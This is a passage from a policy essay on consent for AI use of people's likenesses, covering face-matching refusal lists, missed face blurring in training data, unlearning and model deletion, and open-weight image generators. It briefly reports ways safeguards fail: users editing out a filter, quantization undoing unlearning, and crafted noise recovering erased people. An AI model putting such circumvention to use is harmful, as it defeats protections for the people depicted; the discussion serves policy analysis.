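The 2026 film contract is much weaker on training. If a studio sells an outside company the right to train a commercially available AI system on its films, it must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal, including any payment. It doesn't have to ask the actors. Although the union has the power to shut down Hollywood production, it has so far won a requirement for individual consent for replicas but not for training.

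### Enforcing refusals may require a face database

Asking Marta to approve a picture takes a one-to-one comparison, but keeping a list of people who never want to be depicted requires the service to compare every uploaded face with everyone on the list.

Suppose a million people enrol, and the software wrongly declares two different people to be the same once in a million comparisons. These figures are illustrative. A stranger who isn't on the list uploads his own photograph. The chance that one comparison goes right is 0.999999, so, if errors are independent, the chance that all million go right is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times:

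1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 0.368 = 0.632

The search therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one false match, so an error rate that is excellent for unlocking a phone would make this list unusable.

Good search systems use a much stricter setting. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software, ranks systems at a setting where only 0.3% of searches for people outside the database produce a false match. With 1.6 million people in the database, that is about one false match in 530 million comparisons. At this setting, the best systems still miss fewer than 1% of the people who are in the database when both pictures are police mugshots.

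For a million enrolled people, the same setting would reduce the false-match risk from 63% to about 0.2% per search. That is low enough for a list to work, but a popular service whose users uploaded ten million faces a day would still produce about 19,000 false matches daily. It would also miss more people in holiday snapshots than in mugshots, since NIST finds many more misses when people are looking away from the camera.

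The errors would affect some groups more than others. In 2019 NIST found that many one-to-one face recognition systems produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. A service using one of these systems would refuse those users' own selfies more often. It could let them prove their identity with a live video, but they would have to do so more often too.

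YouTube already runs a search of this kind. Since October 2025, creators in its partner programme have been able to submit an identity document and a selfie video so that YouTube can look for their faces in other people's uploads. The creator reviews the matches and decides whether to request removal, so a false match does little damage. An image generator couldn't safely copy this method, because showing possible matches to the enrolled person would mean sending her strangers' private photographs.

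The database is also a risk, because anyone who stole it could identify people in the street, as Clearview AI's customers do. To find the people who have refused, the company must measure the faces of everyone else, including those who never agreed to that. In Europe, these measurements would be biometric data used to identify people, which a company cannot process on the basis of legitimate interests alone.

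A rule that requires permission by default avoids most of this, because the service doesn't need to search for anyone. The service refuses to make Marta's picture unless she takes part. A refusal list makes more sense for famous people, because users type their names into the request. The company can block the text "Bryan Cranston" without measuring any faces, although users will try to get around the block with misspellings and descriptions.

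### Faces that filters leave in training data

Developers can't ask everyone on the web for consent, as the ChatGPT case made clear, but they could blur strangers' faces before training. The download program for DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned pictures, blurs every face that a detector finds unless the person downloading the collection switches the blurring off.

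Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, tested how well it worked. They ran a second detector, made by Amazon, on 100,000 random pictures and looked at those in which it found a face and the original detector had found none. There were 1,445. The researchers checked each one by hand:

| What the picture showed | Number |
|---|---|
| A real human face | 854 |
| A drawing or cartoon | 357 |
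| No face | 234 |

0.85% of the random pictures contained a real face that the blurring had missed. Across the whole collection, that comes to about 109 million pictures, and the researchers give a range of 100 to 119 million. The true number is probably higher, because Amazon's detector also misses faces and the count leaves out group photographs in which the original detector found only some of the people.

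Most of the missed faces were under 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20, and many would be hard to recognise. But Hong and colleagues also found clear portraits. Of the 854 pictures, 52 came with a name and 48 showed a young child.

Blurring faces is still worthwhile. In tests reported with CommonPool, models trained to match pictures with captions performed about as well on blurred faces as on unblurred ones. This supports the argument that Meta doesn't need Marta's face to teach a chatbot local slang, but it doesn't help a company that wants to generate realistic faces.

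The collection's opt-out is much less useful. People can search for their pictures with an online tool and ask for removal, but they first have to suspect that the pictures are there. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a similar collection, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

Deletion is complicated because CommonPool is a list of links, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. By April 2025, about a fifth of the links in the researchers' sample no longer worked. If Marta's friend deleted the beach photograph, developers who had already downloaded it would still have their copies, though later developers wouldn't receive it. People had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets about 2.2 million times.

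### Withdrawal after training

If Marta agrees to training and later changes her mind, deleting her photograph doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. The company has three options: retrain the model without the photograph, try to remove the photograph's influence from the existing model, or delete the model.

#### Training again

Retraining a model without a photograph is the only method certain to remove the photograph's influence, but the cost varies enormously between models. Training the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of processor time and cost roughly $600,000. Retraining it monthly to honour withdrawals of consent would have cost about $7.2 million a year. Sehwag and colleagues trained a smaller image generator for $1,890 (*Stretching Each Dollar*, 2024). Retraining that one monthly would cost less than $23,000 a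 year, which even a small company could probably afford. The largest models cost far more to train than either of these.

Developers can also prepare for people to withdraw consent. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes dividing the training data into parts and training a model on each. If Marta's photograph is in one of 20 parts, the company retrains only the model for that part. But each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data, and image generators need a great deal of it.

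#### Making a model forget

Unlearning methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. To remove a film star's likeness, a developer might train the model a little further so that the star's name produces an ordinary stranger. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to retrain the model, and it appears to work in a simple test.

Unlearning has done worse in more demanding tests. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods meant to preserve a language model's usefulness and found that the models retained, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, a routine way to make a model run on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding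 undid much of the change.

Image generators have a similar weakness. They start from random noise, and in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky and colleagues (2025) found starting noise that still led supposedly cleaned models to produce pictures of the erased objects and people. An ordinary user wouldn't stumble on that noise, so unlearning may be enough to stop casual requests for the star. But unlearning is not deletion, which OpenAI told the Canadian regulators is not currently feasible.

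Unlearning would also do very little for Marta. The model usually can't produce her face from her name, so there is nothing to erase and no test to confirm the erasure, and her colleague could still upload her photograph. People whose pictures a model has memorised have a much better reason to insist on removal. Researchers cited by Hong and colleagues recovered more than a thousand training pictures from image generators.

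#### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have already made companies destroy models. In 2021 a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete users' photographs and the models trained on them. Everalbum had switched on face recognition by default for many users. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to similar terms over face recognition in its shops. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion also accepts that regulators may order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully, if milder measures aren't enough.

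These orders suit companies that should never have collected the data, because they take away the benefit of breaking the law. But they make little sense when one person withdraws consent. If a company had to delete a generator that millions of people use because Marta changed her mind, few companies would risk asking for consent.

Under a better rule, if Marta withdrew her consent, the company would immediately stop using her photograph, leave it out of every later model and retire the old model within, say, two years. AI companies replace their models often enough for this to be realistic, as OpenAI's retirement of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shows. But the company would have to build the replacement from data without the photograph, since a model trained further from the old weights would still be influenced by it.

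### What small developers would pay

A consent check costs a small company about as much as a large one. If an outside firm charges 50 cents to compare Marta's video with her photograph, and the image service earns 5 cents per picture, the service would have to sell ten pictures to cover one check. It would probably stop accepting photographs of other people, or charge more for them.

That would be a loss to somebody who wanted to make a birthday card, but it wouldn't drive small developers out of business. They could keep generating invented people, landscapes and pictures of their own users. They could also buy the checks ready-made, since a developer who uses Speechify only has to add one request to its software. Keeping records of training data and retraining models are more likely to be expensive.

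Legislators could exempt small companies, as some privacy laws do. The GDPR applies to companies of any size, while California's law generally covers businesses that have revenue above about $25 million or trade in large amounts of personal data, as Hong and colleagues explain. Exempting small companies from record-keeping and audits would be reasonable. Exempting them from the consent check would be a serious mistake, because a two-person company can run an app that turns photographs of people into fake nudes.

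### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it privately. A consent rule is hardest to apply to these open-weight models, because the developer never sees the requests. If Marta withdraws her consent, the developer can publish a new version, but it can't delete the old one from other people's computers. Users can also remove safeguards. For example, Stable Diffusion's original filter for sexual pictures was separate software that people could switch off by editing the code.

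*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons that make open image generators depict a particular person. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the add-ons depicted women. Someone with a good home computer could make one in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs.

Leaving data out of training is more durable than trying to remove it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered texts about biological weapons from a language model's training data. The model resisted attempts to teach it the missing material far better than models with safeguards added afterwards, but it could still use the information when somebody included it in a request. Similarly, a model trained without a person's face could presumably still use a photograph of that face if a user supplied one.

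A ban on publishing weights would prevent this only for future models, and it would make those models harder for researchers to inspect. Hong and colleagues could count the faces in CommonPool because the dataset is open. They worried that audits like theirs might encourage companies to disclose even less about their training data, and a consent rule that punished only what outsiders could see would strengthen that incentive.

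The websites that host models and add-ons are easier to regulate. In May 2025 Civitai, one of the largest, banned add-ons that depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. A law could require every such host to demand proof of the depicted person's consent, and could apply the full set of duties to any company that runs an open model as a service. Marta's colleague could then no longer download a ready-made add-on of her, or use a commercial site to make the picture, without her approval. He could still make it with 20 photographs and his own computer, so the law would have to apply when he shared it.
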